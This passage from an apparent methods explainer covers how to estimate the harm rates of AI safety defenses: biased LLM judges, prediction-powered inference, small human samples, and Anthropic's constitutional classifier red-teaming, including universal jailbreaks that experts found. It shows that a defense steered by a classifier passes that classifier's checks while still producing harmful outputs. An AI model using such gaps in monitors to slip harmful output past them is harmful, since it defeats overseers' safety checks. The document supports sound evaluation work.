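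Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased even when the labeled and test sets have different rates of harm, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A defense that selects outputs is likely to violate this condition. In the earlier example with plain and oblique answers, a second judge caught 90% of ordinary harmful answers but only 49% of harmful answers that had passed the guiding classifier.

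Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a judge's error rates can mislead when they are shared across models. On biology questions from a standard exam benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler corrected a judge's verdicts on both models with one set of error rates, which put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was far worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

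Estimating the judge's error rates from undefended outputs alone, and then using them to correct the defended flag rate, would repeat this mistake. In the example with plain and oblique answers, the judge ranked a defense with a harm rate of 8% as safer than one with 5%. Correcting both flag rates with the judge's ordinary sensitivity would give about 4.3% and 5%, so the more harmful defense would still look safer.

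### Prediction-powered inference

A different method doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's flag rate on a large set of outputs and adds the judge's average error on a smaller set that people have labeled:

harm rate ≈ flag rate on the large set + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labeled set

Suppose the judge flags 3% of 2,000 defended outputs as harmful. In another 300, people find 11 harmful and the judge flags 8. On that sample, the judge's rate is 1 percentage point too low, so the corrected estimate of the harmful rate is 3% + 1% = 4%.

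The method works only if people label a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, chosen without regard to the judge's verdict or the true label. Researchers can deliberately read more of the suspicious outputs if they weight each label by the inverse of its chance of being chosen. Lee and colleagues correctly object that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when harm is more or less common in the labeled set than in the test set, but this doesn't apply when the labeled outputs are drawn at random from the defended outputs themselves.

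Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, under random sampling, prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples than the sensitivity and specificity correction, unless the judge is perfect. When they estimated how often people preferred one chatbot to another, using 40 to 50 human labels per comparison, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the correction and 35 to 44 points wide with prediction-powered inference. A refinement called PPI++ narrowed the intervals to 27 to 30 points by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

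This makes the method fairly safe to use with a poor judge. If the judge were the defense's own guiding classifier and it passed every output, the formula would return the share of harmful outputs in the human sample. The estimates can still be inaccurate. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ with separate labels for each model put the right model ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision. This changed the ranking of attacks, and in one case best-of-n sampling went from the strongest attack to the weakest. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. The equivalent for a defense would be to run each prompt several times and label several accepted outputs, which would reveal prompts on which nearly every accepted output is harmful.

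### What a small human sample can establish

If a share h of a defense's outputs is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n outputs contains no harmful ones is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for h gives the 95% upper limit on h when the sample has no harmful outputs, which is close to 3/n. The limit is therefore about 3% for a sample of 100, 1% for 300, and 0.1% for 3,000. One harmful output among 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

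The limits hold only if the readers recognize every harmful output. If they catch only 80% of harmful outputs, finding none in a sample of 100 gives an upper limit of 3.7%. The outputs should also come from different prompts, since ten outputs for each of ten prompts provide much less information than one output for each of a hundred.

Samples of this size can't separate two good defenses, but they can expose a bad failure. In the resampling example where harm is concentrated on a fifth of the prompts, 18% of the delivered outputs are harmful and the guiding classifier flags none. Someone who read 20 randomly chosen delivered outputs would have a 98% chance of finding at least one harmful one. Reading such a sample is probably the easiest useful check for anyone who publishes a flag rate of zero.

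### How Anthropic tests its deployed classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to block dangerous answers from its Claude models in live use. The tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++* use a separate measure of harm, because the harmful answers that classifiers miss can't be identified from the classifiers' own verdicts. Red-teamers try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models write a checklist for each question, based on the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer that gets through counts as harmful if it scores at least half as well on the checklist as the unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight questions counts as a "high-risk vulnerability".

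Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 attempts on the newest, or 0.019 and 0.005 per thousand attempts. The paper describes the newest system as the most robust of those tested. That may well be true, but a count of one is weak evidence because the 95% interval for the rate extends to about 0.028 per thousand, which is above the older system's rate. The campaigns also differed in the guarded model, the rewards and four of the eight questions. The effort is also informative. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the newest system, and the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

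To measure inconvenience to ordinary users, the researchers ran the newest system on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which could include some harmful ones. The low rate is evidence that the system rarely inconveniences users, and nobody uses it as evidence of safety.

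These tests also have weaknesses. The graders are language models too, and an answer that gets 45% of the unguarded model's checklist score doesn't count as a successful attack. When the researchers compared ensembles of classifiers, they chose the weights that minimized attack success on the test set, although equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair. Failing to find an attack is also weak evidence of safety unless the search was thorough. No participant in the bounty program found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against an intermediate version of the system, but experts outside the program later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic's first-generation classifiers had cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, yet participants in a public challenge still found one universal jailbreak. The researchers conclude that regular human red-teaming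 must complement synthetic benchmarks, which developers can overfit.

### A worked report for a hypothetical defense

Fiedler's checklist for reporting judge-based results includes how researchers corrected the estimate, where the human labels came from, what the intervals cover, and the judge's error rates on each system. The table below applies the checklist to a hypothetical defense that steers a model's answers with up to ten calls to a guiding classifier. The test uses 2,000 fresh harmful prompts. For each method, people also label 400 additional outputs, chosen at random from the same kind of run. Nobody uses those labels for tuning. Blocked answers count as harmless refusals.

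| | No defense | Block and refuse | Best-of-10 | Steering defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the guiding classifier per prompt | 0 | 1 | 10 | Up to 10 |
| Flag rate, guiding classifier | 22.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Flag rate, independent judge | 24.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Harmful outputs among 400 labeled by people | 96 | 8 | 24 | 26 |
| Harmful outputs that the independent judge flagged | 86 of 96 | 5 of 8 | 14 of 24 | 11 of 26 |
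| Harmless outputs that the independent judge flagged | 12 of 304 | 3 of 392 | 7 of 376 | 6 of 374 |
| Harm rate by prediction-powered inference (95% interval) | 23.5% (20.5 to 26.5) | 2.0% (0.7 to 3.3) | 5.8% (3.5 to 8.0) | 6.3% (3.9 to 8.6) |
| Refusals on a separate set of harmless prompts | 2% | 9% | 3% | 5% |

Steering cuts harmful outputs by 22 points, to zero, when measured by the same classifier that guides it. The estimated real reduction is about 17 points (95% interval 13 to 21), so the classifier overstates the reduction by about 5 points.

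Both automated judges rank steering ahead of best-of-10, but the human labels don't support that ranking. The independent judge caught 90% of the harmful outputs produced without a defense but only 42% of those produced with steering. If the developers had labeled only undefended outputs and used the resulting error rates to correct the steering result, they would have reported a harm rate of about 0.1% instead of 6.3%.

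Blocking leaves the least harm and refuses the most harmless requests, so the choice between it and the other two depends on how much each kind of error matters. The intervals account for the random choice of prompts and labeled outputs, but not for mistakes by the human labelers. On this evidence, the developers could claim that steering removes roughly three-quarters of harmful outputs on prompts like these, but not that it works better than drawing ten answers and keeping the one that the same classifier scores best.
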